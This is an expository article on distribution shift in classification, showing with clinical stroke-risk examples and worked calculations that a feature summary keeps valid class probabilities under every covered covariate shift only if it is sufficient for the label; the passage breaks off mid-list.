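# When a Low-Dimensional Summary of the Features Stays Valid Under Distribution Shift, and Why Sufficiency Is a Strong Requirement

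## What does it mean for a class probability to stay valid when the data change?

A classifier uses measurements on a case to predict its category, or the probability of each category. Its developers fit it to cases whose category they know, then apply it to cases whose category they do not. If both groups come from the same population, the probabilities remain valid for the new cases, apart from estimation error. Often the second group comes from a different population, as when a spam filter is applied to next year's mail or a hospital adopts a risk score that general practitioners developed. Researchers call this difference distribution shift, or dataset shift. A classifier also rarely uses everything on record about a case. It usually works from a summary of the measurements, such as a point score or a few chosen variables, and its probabilities are then conditional on that summary.

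Stroke prevention is a simple example. Atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, raises the risk of stroke. Anticoagulant drugs lower that risk but can cause serious bleeding, so doctors want to estimate a patient's stroke risk before they prescribe them. The usual tool, the CHA₂DS₂-VASc score, summarizes a patient's record as a number from 0 to 9. Patients get two points for being 75 or older and two for an earlier stroke or transient ischemic attack. They get one point each for heart failure, hypertension, diabetes, vascular disease, being 65 to 74, and being female.

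*Ischemic stroke risk estimation in patients without oral anticoagulation* (Wicke, Schaller and colleagues, 2019) used insurance records to follow 30,229 untreated patients in southern Germany. Patients with a score of 3 had 1.3 ischemic strokes (strokes from a blocked vessel) per 100 person-years. An earlier study of a Swedish hospital registry had found 3.2 for the same score. The gap may be due to differences between hospital patients and a broad insured population, differences in how the two sources recorded strokes, or both. A doctor weighing the risk of stroke against the risk of bleeding would interpret a score of 3 quite differently depending on which rate they used.

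### Features, labels and two populations

Suppose that a general practice has followed its patients for a year and that a hospital wants to use the results. The features X are a patient's age, sex and diagnoses. The label Y is 1 if the patient has a stroke within the year and 0 otherwise. The practice's patients form the source distribution P, for which both features and labels are known. The hospital's patients form the target distribution Q. Their features are known, but their labels will not be known for a year.

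The class probability is the probability of the label given the features, η(x) = P(Y=1 | X=x). Many authors call it the posterior probability. A summary T = T(X) is any function of the features: the score is one, and so is the bare fact that a patient scores 2 or more. Every summary has its own class probability, P(Y=1 | T=t), which in the example is the fraction of the practice's patients with score t who go on to have a stroke. It stays valid in the hospital if

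P(Y=1 | T=t) = Q(Y=1 | T=t)

for every value t that occurs there.

A model can fail this condition while still ranking patients well, because the condition concerns the probabilities themselves. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2023) describes how EuroSCORE, a model of death in hospital after heart surgery, performed on 317,292 operations in Great Britain and Ireland between 2001 and 2011. At the start of the period, the average predicted risk was 5.6% and actual mortality was 4.1%. By the end, the average predicted risk had risen to 7.6% and mortality had fallen to 2.8%. Over the same years, the model's ability to rank patients who died above patients who survived showed no systematic decline. The same can happen between two hospitals. *A clinical-deep learning model for prolonged length of stay* reports a model whose probabilities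 were almost perfect at its home hospital but markedly underestimated risk at a second one, where the model still separated high-risk from low-risk patients very well.

"Class-conditional probability" could mean the probability of a class given a summary, P(Y | T), but in most of the literature "class-conditional" refers to the distribution of the features within a class, P(X | Y), such as the mix of ages and diagnoses among patients who had a stroke. Moreo (2025), in *On the Interconnections of Calibration, Quantification, and Classifier Accuracy Prediction*, calls the first "posterior" and the second "class-conditional". The quantity that has to stay valid is P(Y | T). Under one of the two standard kinds of shift, it can change a great deal even though P(X | Y) stays the same.

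### Covariate shift and label shift

Under covariate shift the distribution of the features changes while the class probability given those features does not:

P(X) ≠ Q(X), but P(Y | X) = Q(Y | X).

In an invented example, 20% of patients at the practice and 60% of patients at the hospital have diabetes. In both places, the risk of stroke is 3% for patients with diabetes and 1% for patients without it.

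Hidetoshi Shimodaira introduced the term "covariate shift" in 2000. Amos Storkey illustrates it with smoking and lung cancer in the opening chapter of *Dataset Shift in Machine Learning* (2009), edited by Quiñonero-Candela, Sugiyama and colleagues. A public smoking ban changes how common each smoking habit is, but a person with given habits has the same risk of lung cancer as before.

Under label shift, also known as prior probability shift, the class frequencies change while the features within each class keep their distribution:

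P(Y) ≠ Q(Y), but P(X | Y) = Q(X | Y).

Suppose 5% of patients with chest pain at the practice and 20% at the hospital are having a heart attack. In both places, an electrocardiogram is abnormal in 80% of heart attacks and 10% of other cases.

By Bayes' rule, the probability of a heart attack given an abnormal electrocardiogram is 0.04 / (0.04 + 0.095), about 30%, at the practice and 0.16 / (0.16 + 0.08), about 67%, at the hospital. The class probability is more than twice as high at the hospital, even though the class-conditional distribution is the same in both places.

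Which of the two assumptions is plausible depends partly on the direction of causation. *A causal viewpoint on prediction model performance under changes in case-mix* (van Amsterdam, 2024) associates covariate shift with prognosis, where present characteristics help to cause a later outcome, and label shift with diagnosis, where an existing disease causes the symptoms. If that is right, the ranking performance of diagnostic models should vary less from place to place, since it depends only on P(X | Y). In published validations of cardiovascular models, the change in ranking performance did vary about eight times as much for prognostic models as for diagnostic ones. However, the comparison included only 11 diagnostic models, and the data contained no usable figures on predicted probabilities, so the theory's claims about those probabilities, which matter most here, were not tested. Many real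 models also use both causes and effects of the outcome as features, such as age, which is a risk factor for a disease, and the disease's symptoms.

Covariate shift has a simple mechanism behind it in one situation: when the choice of cases depends on the features alone. Suppose that the hospital receives each patient with a chance proportional to some weight w(x). Then

Q(y | x) = w(x) P(x, y) / [w(x) P(x, 0) + w(x) P(x, 1)] = P(y | x),

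because the weight cancels. *TAFFY* (2026), a paper on a prediction model for tabular data, manufactures covariate shift in this way. It picks a random centre in the space of features and gives each row of a table a weight that falls off exponentially with its distance from that centre.

The cancellation works only if w depends only on X. If general practitioners also refer patients who look frail, and frailty is not on the record, the hospital's patients will tend to be worse off at the same recorded age and diagnoses, so P(Y | X) ≠ Q(Y | X). Adding frailty to X may restore the equality. Covariate shift is therefore relative to a chosen set of features, and a claim that two populations differ by covariate shift needs to name them. In *Risk of Ischemic Stroke after Intracranial Hemorrhage in Patients with Atrial Fibrillation*, patients with a stroke score of 2 had a stroke rate of 0.8% if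 they had no haemorrhage on record and 4.8% after a bleed in the brain. Two hospitals might therefore have the same class probability given the score and the bleeding history, but different class probabilities given the score alone.

A similar dependence affects the distribution of features within a class. *A generalized approach to label shift* (2025) points out that the within-class distribution of some features can change merely because certain other features have become more or less common, even if it stays the same once one also conditions on those other features.

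### Where the source has no data

A practice that has never treated anyone on dialysis can estimate nothing about the stroke risk of dialysis patients. The formal guard against this situation is absolute continuity of the target with respect to the source: for every set N of feature values,

P(X ∈ N) = 0 implies Q(X ∈ N) = 0.

We assume that any set of feature values with probability zero in the source also has probability zero in the target. Without this condition, it is meaningless to ask whether a class probability stays valid, because probability theory determines P(Y | X=x) only up to sets with probability zero under the source distribution P, and any value is allowed on those sets. Chen and Xia (2026) conclude in *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* that the average of a source class probability over the target is arbitrary when the target gives positive probability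 to feature values outside the source.

Tasche (2022), in *Class Prior Estimation under Covariate Shift*, considers the extreme case of two populations with no feature values in common. They always satisfy the definition of covariate shift, because a single function can equal the source's class probability on the source's feature values and the target's class probability on the target's. But nobody could learn the function's values on the target's features from source data.

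In the same paper, Tasche calls absolute continuity a "harmless" requirement, while *Factorizable Joint Shift Revisited* (Tasche, 2026) calls it "rather strong". Both descriptions are fair. The requirement is strong in practice, since new populations do bring new kinds of case. But assuming it is reasonable when testing a summary, because if a summary fails even when the source covers the target, there is little reason to use it when coverage is missing too.

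Absolute continuity also guarantees that the density ratio exists:

r(x) = dQ_X/dP_X(x).

The density ratio r(x) measures how much more or less common the feature value x is in the target than in the source. If a combination of age and diagnoses describes 10% of the practice's patients and 30% of the hospital's, its density ratio is 3. Multiplying by r turns an average over the source into an average over the target, so E_Q[g(X)] = E_P[r(X) g(X)] for any function g whose average exists. Many authors therefore call the ratios importance weights. When selection depends on the features alone, as above, r(x) is w(x) divided by its source average.

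Moreo describes one way to estimate the ratio, which is to train a second classifier to tell target cases from source cases. If the two samples are the same size and the classifier puts the probability that a case comes from the target at p, the estimated ratio for that case is p/(1 − p). For the combination above, p would be 0.75, which again gives a ratio of 3.

### Why people reduce the features

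The stroke score has ten values, but its three age bands and six yes-or-no items make 3 × 2⁶ = 192 possible patient profiles. Wicke and colleagues observed 961 ischemic strokes, an average of about five per profile, which is too few to estimate 192 separate risks with any confidence. Ten more yes-or-no items would raise the number of profiles to 196,608, more than six for every patient in the study. A statistical model can use data from some profiles to estimate the risk in others, but only by assuming something about how risk varies between them.

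Density ratios raise the same difficulty. The more features the second classifier receives, the more often it can identify where a patient comes from, and as p approaches 1, a small error in p becomes a large error in p/(1 − p). *Efficient and Provable Algorithms for Covariate Shift* (2025) studies the basic task of estimating an average over the target from labelled source data. No efficient method solves this task in general, so an efficient method has to assume some restriction on either the class probability or the two feature distributions.

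A summary seems to get around all this. Suppose the hospital wants to know how many strokes to expect. Under covariate shift the correct answer is the average of the full class probability over its own patients,

Q(Y=1) = E_Q[η(X)],

which requires η for every profile. With the score, the hospital could instead count its patients at each value and apply the practice's ten rates:

Σ_t Q(T=t) P(Y=1 | T=t).

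Tasche considers the most extreme simplification of this kind, in which T is the output of a single yes-or-no classifier and the sum has two terms. The simplification is valid if the class rates given T are the same in both distributions. If they differ, errors at different values of T may or may not cancel in the total.

Using only ten rates also has practical advantages. They fit on a card, and a committee can read them and object to any one of them. When labels from the new hospital arrive, re-estimating ten numbers takes far fewer patients than refitting a model with hundreds of inputs. *Before Sepsis Strikes*, a review of models that predict infection after abdominal surgery, notes that local recalibration may be necessary because the mix of patients, coding habits and laboratory routines all differ between institutions. Until those labels arrive, the hospital has only the practice's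 rates to use.

One recurring theme of the field, according to the preface to Quiñonero-Candela and colleagues, is the search for projections of the data that make training and test populations look more alike without losing the ability to predict.

### What a summary leaves out

The information set of a summary is the collection of all yes-or-no questions about a case that can be answered from the summary's value alone. Mathematicians call this the sigma-algebra generated by the summary. For example, the information set of the stroke score includes "Is the score at least 4?" but not "Does the patient have diabetes?", because a patient with a score of 3 may or may not have diabetes. If a summary records only whether the score is 2 or more, its information set contains four questions: whether the score is 2 or more, whether it is less than 2, and two trivial questions whose answers are always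 yes and always no.

Doubling every score would change the numbers but not the information set. A summary T is computed from the features X, so its information set always lies inside theirs. It matters which questions about X can no longer be answered from T, and the number of coordinates is a poor guide to that. Some of these questions may have no bearing on the label Y once T is known. If none of them does, so that P(Y | T) = P(Y | X), statisticians call the summary sufficient for the label.

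Van Amsterdam proves that a perfectly calibrated model stays perfectly calibrated when only the distribution of the features changes and the source covers the target. The proof assumes that the model's output equals η(x) for every patient who can occur. His own definition of calibration is weaker, requiring only that, for example, one in ten patients who receive an output of 10% have the outcome. A score can meet that definition while assigning 10% to equal numbers of patients with risks of 2% and 18%, and the proof does not show that such a score stays calibrated.

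Label shift does pass to every summary of the features, as Tasche notes. For covariate shift, with a target that the source covers, the matter is open until someone answers the following question:

If P(Y | X) = Q(Y | X), does P(Y | T) = Q(Y | T) follow?

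## Why can discarding information about the inputs make class probabilities wrong?

A class probability given a summary is an average over the cases that share the summary's value. The mix of those cases can differ between populations, so a probability that is correct in one population can be wrong in another.

A 78-year-old man with no other diagnosis on his record and a 60-year-old man with hypertension and diabetes can both have a stroke score of 2. Suppose, for illustration, that the older man's risk of a stroke within the year is 3% and the younger man's is 1%, at both the practice and the hospital. If the practice has equal numbers of each kind of patient and no others with this score, 2% of its patients with a score of 2 will have a stroke within the year. If 80% of the hospital's patients with that score resemble the older man and the rest resemble the younger man, the rate there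 is 0.8 × 3% + 0.2 × 1% = 2.6%. The practice's rate is therefore too low for the hospital, even though each kind of patient has the same risk in both places.

According to Van Calster and colleagues, patients' demographics, risk factors and severity of disease usually differ notably between medical centres, even when the centres select patients by the same criteria. Counting how many patients have each score will not reveal all of these differences, because two hospitals can have the same number of patients at every score but a different mix of patients within each score.

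### An average with different weights

When the features take finitely many values, the two class probabilities are

P(Y=1 | T=t) = Σ η(x) P(X=x | T=t),

Q(Y=1 | T=t) = Σ η(x) Q(X=x | T=t),

where both sums run over the inputs x with T(x) = t. Covariate shift guarantees that η is the same in both lines. It guarantees nothing about the weights, which are the proportions in which the different inputs occur among cases with the value t.

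In *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations*, Johansson, Sontag and Ranganath (2019) write the target average as an integral over all inputs that a learned representation maps to the same point. Tasche objects that their formula divides by zero if the representation has a continuous distribution, because each point then has probability zero. This is a problem with the notation, and conditional expectations avoid it without changing the mechanism. E_P[g(X) | T] is the average of g(X) among source cases that share a value of T, and it is rigorously defined for continuous summaries too.

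### The gap identity

Suppose that the source covers the target, so that the density ratio r exists. Among target cases with the value t, the share of an input x is proportional to r(x) P(X=x | T=t). These products add up to E_P[r(X) | T=t], so dividing by that total turns them into proportions. The target class probability is therefore

Q(Y=1 | T) = E_P[r(X) η(X) | T] / E_P[r(X) | T].

Tasche (2023), in *Invariance assumptions for class distribution estimation*, derives an equivalent formula from a general version of Bayes' rule. That formula uses the label Y instead of η(X), which doesn't change the average because r depends only on the features.

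The divisor is the density ratio of the summary itself, as Jiao, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Latent-Space Importance Weighting under Covariate Shift*, prove.

The source class probability is P(Y=1 | T) = E_P[η(X) | T]. Subtracting it gives

Q(Y=1 | T) − P(Y=1 | T) = (E_P[r(X) η(X) | T] − E_P[r(X) | T] E_P[η(X) | T]) / E_P[r(X) | T].

The numerator is a covariance, the average of a product minus the product of the averages. So

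**Q(Y=1 | T) − P(Y=1 | T) = Cov_P(η(X), r(X) | T) / E_P[r(X) | T].**

Among inputs with the same value of T, the covariance is positive when those with a higher class probability also tend to have a higher density ratio. For example, if a hospital attracts the sicker patients at every score, its stroke rate at every score will be higher than the practice's.

In the example of the two men, suppose that a score of 2 is equally common in both places. The density ratio r is then 0.8/0.5 = 1.6 for patients like the older man and 0.2/0.5 = 0.4 for patients like the younger one, with an average of 1. The covariance is (1.6 × 3% + 0.4 × 1%)/2 − 1 × 2% = 0.6%, which is the gap between 2% and 2.6%. If a score of 2 were twice as common at the hospital, both ratios would double, and so would the covariance and the divisor, so the gap would still be 0.6 percentage points. The gap depends only on the relative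 sizes of r among cases with the same summary value.

A similar expression describes nonresponse bias in surveys. When some people do not answer a questionnaire, the bias in the respondents' total depends on the covariance between a person's answer and their probability of responding, a result that *Dealing with nonresponse in survey sampling* (2012) credits to Bethlehem. The respondents correspond to the target, and the probability of responding corresponds to r.

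### When the gap is zero

The class probability at t stays valid exactly when the covariance there is zero. The covariance is zero whenever η is constant among the inputs that share the value t. If the two men had the same risk of stroke, it would not matter how many of each the hospital received. Whether η is constant among those inputs depends only on the source, so if this holds for every value of the summary, the class probabilities stay valid for any target that the source covers.

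The covariance is also zero if r is constant among inputs that share a value. For example, the hospital can have many more patients with a score of 2, as long as the mix of patients with that score is the same. Whether r is constant in this way depends on the particular target, and unlabelled data can help to check it.

If only two inputs share a summary value, there is no other way for the gap to vanish. Let a and b be the two inputs, and let π be the proportion of a among source cases with that value. The covariance is then

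π(1 − π)(η(a) − η(b))(r(a) − r(b)),

which is zero only if the class probabilities are equal, the density ratios are equal, or one of the inputs never occurs in the source.

With three or more inputs, η and r can both vary and still be uncorrelated. Suppose that three equally common kinds of patient share a score. Their class probabilities are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.6, and their density ratios are 1.4, 0.5 and 1.1. The source average is 0.3. The target average is

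(1.4 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.2 + 1.1 × 0.6)/3 = 0.3.

Tasche describes the condition for a zero gap as independence between r(X) and the label given T. Independence is enough, but the equation only requires zero covariance. In this example the label depends on r: the chance of a positive label is 0.1 where r is 1.4 and 0.6 where r is 1.1. The covariance is zero only by coincidence, and a target with slightly different proportions would make it nonzero, so relying on it requires evidence about the target.

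### Four kinds of case

In the following example, one summary fails and another succeeds under the same shift. Two features X₁ and X₂ each take the value 0 or 1. In the source, all four combinations are equally common. In the target, X₂ equals 1 with probability 0.8, while X₁ remains evenly split and independent of X₂.

| (X₁, X₂) | η | Source share | Target share | r |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.4 |
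| (0, 1) | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.40 | 1.6 |
| (1, 0) | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.4 |
| (1, 1) | 0.9 | 0.25 | 0.40 | 1.6 |

Suppose a developer keeps X₁ and drops X₂. In the source, the class probability is (0.1 + 0.5)/2 = 0.3 when X₁ = 0 and (0.5 + 0.9)/2 = 0.7 when X₁ = 1. In the target, the corresponding values are

0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.42 and 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.82.

Both have risen by 0.12, which matches the gap identity. For X₁ = 0, the covariance is (0.4 × 0.1 + 1.6 × 0.5)/2 − 1 × 0.3 = 0.12, and the divisor is 1.

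These errors also make the estimated class prior, the overall frequency of positive cases, too low. Since half of the target cases have X₁ = 0, the source's rates give an estimate of 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.50. The true value is 0.5 × 0.42 + 0.5 × 0.82 = 0.62.

Nothing about X₁ on its own would warn the developer, because its distribution is the same in both populations. Its density ratio is 1 everywhere, so weighting the source cases by that ratio changes nothing and the estimate remains 0.50. Weighting them by r(x), the ratio for both features, does give the right class prior:

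(0.4 × 0.1 + 1.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.5 + 1.6 × 0.9)/4 = 0.62.

Tasche proposes this kind of weighting as a cross-check on other estimates of the class prior. The weighting requires the density ratio of the full features, which developers often hope to avoid estimating.

Now suppose the developer keeps the sum X₁ + X₂. The class probabilities given sums of 0, 1 and 2 are 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 in both the source and the target. The combinations (0, 1) and (1, 0) share a sum of 1, and their proportions change from equal shares to four to one. But both have a class probability of 0.5, so any mixture of them does too. The estimated class prior is 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.62, which is correct.

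The sum is not invertible, since you cannot tell from a value of 1 which feature was 1. Johansson and colleagues write that the class probabilities agree for general source and target distributions only if the summary is invertible. Tasche corrects this, noting that invertible summaries are always safe but so are all other sufficient summaries.

Keeping X₂ alone would also work for this target. The class probabilities given X₂ are 0.3 and 0.7 in both populations, because r is constant among cases with the same X₂. If X₁ had shifted instead, X₂ would have failed as X₁ does here, but the sum would have remained valid.

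### Wrong probabilities and a correct total

Errors can also be large when the class prior is the same in the source and the target. Johansson and colleagues give an example with cases spread over a square centred on zero, where a case is positive if its second coordinate is above zero. All source cases lie in the upper-left and lower-right quarters, and all target cases lie in the other two. In the source, a case is positive exactly when its first coordinate is negative, so that coordinate alone predicts the label perfectly. In the target, the same rule is wrong every time.

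The source in that example does not cover the target, but class probabilities can be wrong even when it does. Suppose the source has 95% of its cases in the upper-left and lower-right quarters of the square and 5% in the other two, while the target has these proportions reversed. Both populations now include cases from every part of the square. Given only the sign of the first coordinate, the class probability is 0.05 in the source and 0.95 in the target when the sign is positive, and 0.95 in the source and 0.05 in the target when it is negative.

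Yet the source's rates give a class prior of 0.5 × 0.05 + 0.5 × 0.95 = 0.5, which is correct because the two errors cancel. Each coordinate also has the same distribution in both populations, and only the relation between the coordinates has changed. A correct class prior is therefore weak evidence that a summary's class probabilities are valid, but if the prior is wrong by more than estimation error, at least one of those probabilities must be wrong too.

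### A classifier with one threshold

Tasche uses a wrong total in this way, in an example where the summary is the output of a single yes-or-no classifier. A similar shortcut does work for estimating class priors under label shift, because the classifier's error rates within each class stay the same in the target distribution.

The example has a single feature X. In the source, 30% of cases are positive. X has a normal distribution with mean 1.5 and variance 1 among positive cases, and mean 0 and variance 1 among negative ones. Bayes' rule gives the class probability

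η(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−1.5x + b)), with b = 1.5²/2 + log(0.7/0.3) ≈ 1.97.

The target has the same η, but its X is normally distributed with mean 2.5 and variance 1 + 0.3 × 0.7 × 1.5² = 1.4725, which is also the overall variance of X in the source. Averaging η over this distribution by numerical integration gives the target's true class prior, about 0.76.

Now take a classifier that labels a case positive if X is above 0.75, halfway between the two class means. The estimate takes four steps:

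1. In the source, X exceeds 0.75 in about 77.3% of positive cases and 22.7% of negative ones. The classifier therefore labels 0.3 × 0.773 + 0.7 × 0.227 ≈ 39.1% of all source cases positive.
2. Among those cases, the share of true positives is 0.3 × 0.773 / 0.391 ≈ 0.594. Among the remaining cases, it is 0.3 × 0.227 / 0.609 ≈ 0.112.
3. In the target, the probability that X exceeds 0.75 is about 0.925.
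4. Applying the source's rates to the target gives 0.925 × 0.594 + 0.075 × 0.112 ≈ 0.56.

The estimate is too low by about 0.20 because both of the source's rates are too low for the target. The share of cases that are actually positive is about 0.81 rather than 0.59 above the threshold, and about 0.18 rather than 0.11 below it. Many source cases above the threshold of 0.75 are only just above it, and η(0.75) is 0.3, while the target cases cluster around 2.5, where η is about 0.86. The classifier gives the same output for all cases above the threshold. In that region, η and r both increase with x, so their covariance is positive.

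Moving the threshold does not solve the problem, because the estimate never reaches the true class prior at any threshold Tasche plots. Its highest value is about 0.65, at a threshold near 1.7. At very low or very high thresholds, the estimate returns to 0.30, the source's class prior, because the classifier then gives almost every case the same output.

### Dropping a component

In another of Tasche's examples, the features have two components, F and G. In both populations, G is independent of F and the label together. The class probability given both components therefore depends only on F, and discarding G loses no information about the label.

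If we keep only G, the class probability is P(Y=1 | G) = P(Y=1) in the source and Q(Y=1 | G) = Q(Y=1) in the target. These are equal only if the class prior is the same in both populations, and a shift in F will usually change it. Suppose F is diabetes and G is the last digit of the patient's file number. In the earlier example, diabetes affects 20% of the practice's patients and 60% of the hospital's, and it raises the risk of stroke from 1% to 3%. The risk of stroke given any digit is then 0.2 × 3% + 0.8 × 1% = 1.4% at the practice and 0.6 × 3% + 0.4 × 1% = 2.2% at the hospital.

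An automatic method with an unsuitable objective can choose a summary that doesn't help prediction. Many methods look for a domain-invariant representation, a summary whose distribution is the same in source and target. The last digit of the file number meets that requirement perfectly, even though it is useless for predicting strokes.

Jiao and colleagues give a continuous version. The source features are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, and the class probability increases with X₁ alone. The target density, relative to the source, is 1 + ε(2x₁ − 1) for some ε between 0 and 1, so high values of X₁ become more common. If a representation keeps only X₂, its distribution does not change at all, but its class probability rises by

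ε ∫₀¹ (2u − 1) η(u) du,

where η(u) is the class probability at X₁ = u. In their example the source class probability given X₂ is 0.5. If ε is 0.8 and η rises very steeply from 0 to 1 around the midpoint, the class probability in the target is close to 0.7. More source data would not help, and neither would a perfect estimate of the representation's density ratio, which is already known to be 1.

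### Why the tower property does not help

Covariate shift in the features X does not always carry over to a summary T, and Tasche presents the dropped component as a counterexample. Tasche mentions the opposite conclusion as a natural first guess, and the argument for it is plausible. By the tower property of conditional expectation, the class probability given T is the average of η, the class probability given X, over all cases that share a value of T. Since η is the same in both populations, one might expect these averages to be the same too.

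The tower property is true in each population separately:

P(Y=1 | T) = E_P[η(X) | T],

Q(Y=1 | T) = E_Q[η(X) | T].

E_P[· | T] and E_Q[· | T] are different operations: the first averages over source cases with the same value of T, and the second over target cases with that value. Under covariate shift, the quantity inside the brackets is the same for source and target, but the two averages can still differ.

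Label shift avoids this problem because it fixes the distribution of X within each class. Since T is computed from X, the probability that T equals 3 within a class cannot change if the distribution of X within that class stays the same. Under covariate shift, we condition on T instead, so discarding part of X means averaging the class probabilities over the discarded part, and that average can change when the distribution of X does.

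That average is harmless when η(X) is a function of T, as it is when T = X₁ + X₂ in the four-cell example. Both operations then return η(X) unchanged, whatever mix of cases the target has. Tasche proves that only summaries of this kind are safe for every target that the source covers.

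## Which summaries stay valid for every covariate shift?

Tasche (2022) proved that a summary's class probabilities stay valid under every covariate shift that the source covers if and only if the summary is sufficient for the label. If a summary is not sufficient, its class probabilities are wrong under at least one of these shifts, even though the class probability given the full features has not changed.

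In symbols, the following two statements are equivalent for a source P and a summary T = T(X):

- P(Y=1 | T) = P(Y=1 | X) with probability one in the source.
- P(Y=1 | T) = Q(Y=1 | T) for every target Q that the source covers and that has the same class probability given X.

Sufficiency is a condition on the source alone, where labels are available. A developer who knew that sufficiency held would need to know only that the source covers the target and that covariate shift holds for the full features. Tasche later restated the theorem for any number of classes, where the equalities must hold for each class.

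### Why sufficient summaries are safe

Suppose T is sufficient, and write g(t) for the source's class probability P(Y=1 | T=t). The proof takes three steps:

1. By sufficiency, η(X) = g(T), except perhaps on a set of feature values with probability zero in the source.
2. The source covers the target, so this set also has probability zero in the target. Therefore η(X) = g(T) holds with probability one there too.
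3. Under covariate shift, η is also the target's class probability given X. Averaging it over target cases with the same summary value gives Q(Y=1 | T) = E_Q[η(X) | T] = E_Q[g(T) | T] = g(T).

### Why no other summary is safe

Now suppose that the class probabilities given T are valid for every covered target. To show that T must be sufficient, Tasche uses targets that are parts of the source. Let H be any event with P(H) > 0 that the features determine, such as "the patient is over 75", and let the target Q_H be the source population restricted to H.

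1. The density ratio of Q_H is 1/P(H) inside H and 0 outside it, so the source covers Q_H. The ratio depends only on the features, so the class probability given X does not change.
2. By assumption, the source's class probabilities given T are then valid in Q_H. Their average over Q_H must equal the overall frequency of positive cases there: E_{Q_H}[P(Y=1 | T)] = P(Y=1 | H).
3. Multiplying both sides by P(H) gives E_P[1_H P(Y=1 | T)] = P(Y=1 and H), where 1_H is 1 for cases in H and 0 for all others.
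4. This equation holds for every H, since both sides are zero if P(H) = 0. Only one function of the features satisfies it for every H, apart from differences with probability zero, and that function is by definition P(Y=1 | X). P(Y=1 | T) is a function of the features too, so the two must be equal.

The proof uses only the overall frequency of positive cases in each subgroup. So if the method must work for every covered target, a hospital that wants only a correct total needs the summary to meet the same condition as one that wants the correct probability at each score. Errors at different scores can cancel in one target, but not in all of them.

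The four-cell example from the previous section illustrates the test. Its class probability is 0.1, 0.5 or 0.9 when X₁ + X₂ is 0, 1 or 2. The set H = {X₂ = 1} contains the cells (0, 1) and (1, 1) in equal shares, so the frequency of positive cases in H is (0.5 + 0.9)/2 = 0.7. The source's class probabilities given X₁ are 0.3 for X₁ = 0 and 0.7 for X₁ = 1, which average 0.5 in H. Since 0.5 differs from the actual frequency of 0.7, X₁ is not sufficient.

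A single subgroup can expose a bad summary but cannot clear a good one, as the following table shows.

| Summary | Average of its source probabilities in {X₂ = 1} | Average in {X₁ = 1} |
|---|---|---|
| X₁ | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| X₂ | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| X₁ + X₂ | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| True frequency of positive cases | 0.7 | 0.7 |

X₂ gives the right total in {X₂ = 1} but not in {X₁ = 1}. The sum gives the right total in every subgroup.

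To find a subgroup that exposes any insufficient summary T, let H contain the cases whose class probability is above the average for their summary value, so that η(X) > P(Y=1 | T). Such cases exist in the source whenever T is not sufficient, and among them the summary's probabilities are too low on average. When the summary is X₁, H is exactly {X₂ = 1}. Of the two men with a stroke score of 2, H contains only the older man, whose risk is 3% while the average for that score is 2%.

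Only sufficient summaries avoid error altogether, even if the possible shifts are all mild ones, unlike the drastic shift of restricting a population to a subgroup. Suppose a target takes 95% of its cases from the source as a whole and 5% from H. The covariance in the gap identity is then 5% of what it is for Q_H, so the error is smaller but still not zero. In the four-cell example, the class probability given X₁ = 0 rises from 0.30 to 0.31.

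### Equivalent forms of sufficiency

A summary T is sufficient if and only if η(X) = g(T) for some function g. If T is sufficient, we can take g(t) = P(Y=1 | T=t). Conversely, if η(X) = g(T), we can average η(X) over cases with the same summary value to get P(Y=1 | T) = E_P[g(T) | T] = g(T) = η(X), so T is sufficient.

We can use this form without knowing g. Devroye, Györfi and Lugosi (1996), in *A Probabilistic Theory of Pattern Recognition*, give the example η(x) = exp(−c‖x‖), where ‖x‖ is the length of the feature vector and c is an unknown positive constant. The length is sufficient whatever the value of c, so one number can replace a vector with any number of components. In another example, the features have a normal distribution in each class, with known means m₀ and m₁ and the same variance in every direction. The weighted sum x·(m₁ − m₀) is then sufficient.

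Sufficiency is also equivalent to Y and X being conditionally independent given T, meaning that P(Y=1 | X, T) = P(Y=1 | T). Since T is a function of X, conditioning on both is the same as conditioning on X alone, so the equation becomes P(Y=1 | X) = P(Y=1 | T).

The conditional mutual information I(Y; X | T) measures how far T is from being sufficient. It is the entropy, or remaining uncertainty, of Y given T minus the entropy of Y given X. It is also the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the label's distribution given X and its distribution given T. This divergence is never negative and is zero only if the two distributions are the same, so T is sufficient exactly when I(Y; X | T) = 0. In the four-cell example, the full features and their sum both leave 0.734 bits of uncertainty about the label. X₁ alone leaves 0.881 bits, so dropping X₂ loses 0.147 bits.

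The entropy can be replaced by the average of any strictly concave function of the class probability, a generalization that Devroye and colleagues set as an exercise. The error rate of the best classifier does not qualify because it is the average of min(η, 1 − η), which is concave but not strictly concave. In the four-cell example, the best classifier has a 30% error rate whether it uses both features or X₁ alone, so a developer who compared only error rates would conclude that X₂ is useless.

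The difference appears when the two kinds of error have different costs. Suppose missing a positive case costs 3 and a false alarm costs 2, so acting is better whenever the class probability is above 0.4. With both features, the best policy is to act in every cell except (0, 0), at an average cost of (0.3 + 1 + 1 + 0.2)/4 = 0.625. With X₁ alone, it is to act only when X₁ = 1, at an average cost of (0.9 + 0.6)/2 = 0.75. Devroye and colleagues prove that a summary is sufficient if and only if it allows equally good decisions for every choice of costs. They have in mind someone who must compress data before knowing what decisions others will make with it. Tasche's theorem leads to the same condition when what is unknown is the population others will apply the summary to.

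### Sufficiency for a label and for a parameter

In classical statistics, sufficiency usually concerns a parameter. According to the notebook *Sufficient Statistics*, R. A. Fisher introduced the concept in the 1920s for a summary as informative as the full data. If a coin has an unknown probability θ of landing heads, the number of heads in 100 tosses is sufficient for θ. Given that number, every order of heads and tails is equally likely, whatever θ is, so the order adds no information about θ.

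In Fisher's setting, θ is fixed, and the definition compares the possible distributions of the data, one for each value of θ. In Tasche's theorem, the label is random, there is a single source distribution, and the summary condenses the features of one case instead of a whole sample. In the earlier paper *Calibrating sufficiently* (2021), Tasche acknowledges that the two concepts look different at first glance.

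Adragni and Cook (2009), in *Sufficient dimension reduction and prediction in regression*, give a definition that covers both. They call a function R(X) a sufficient reduction if it meets any one of three conditions:

- Forward: Y has the same distribution given X as given R(X).
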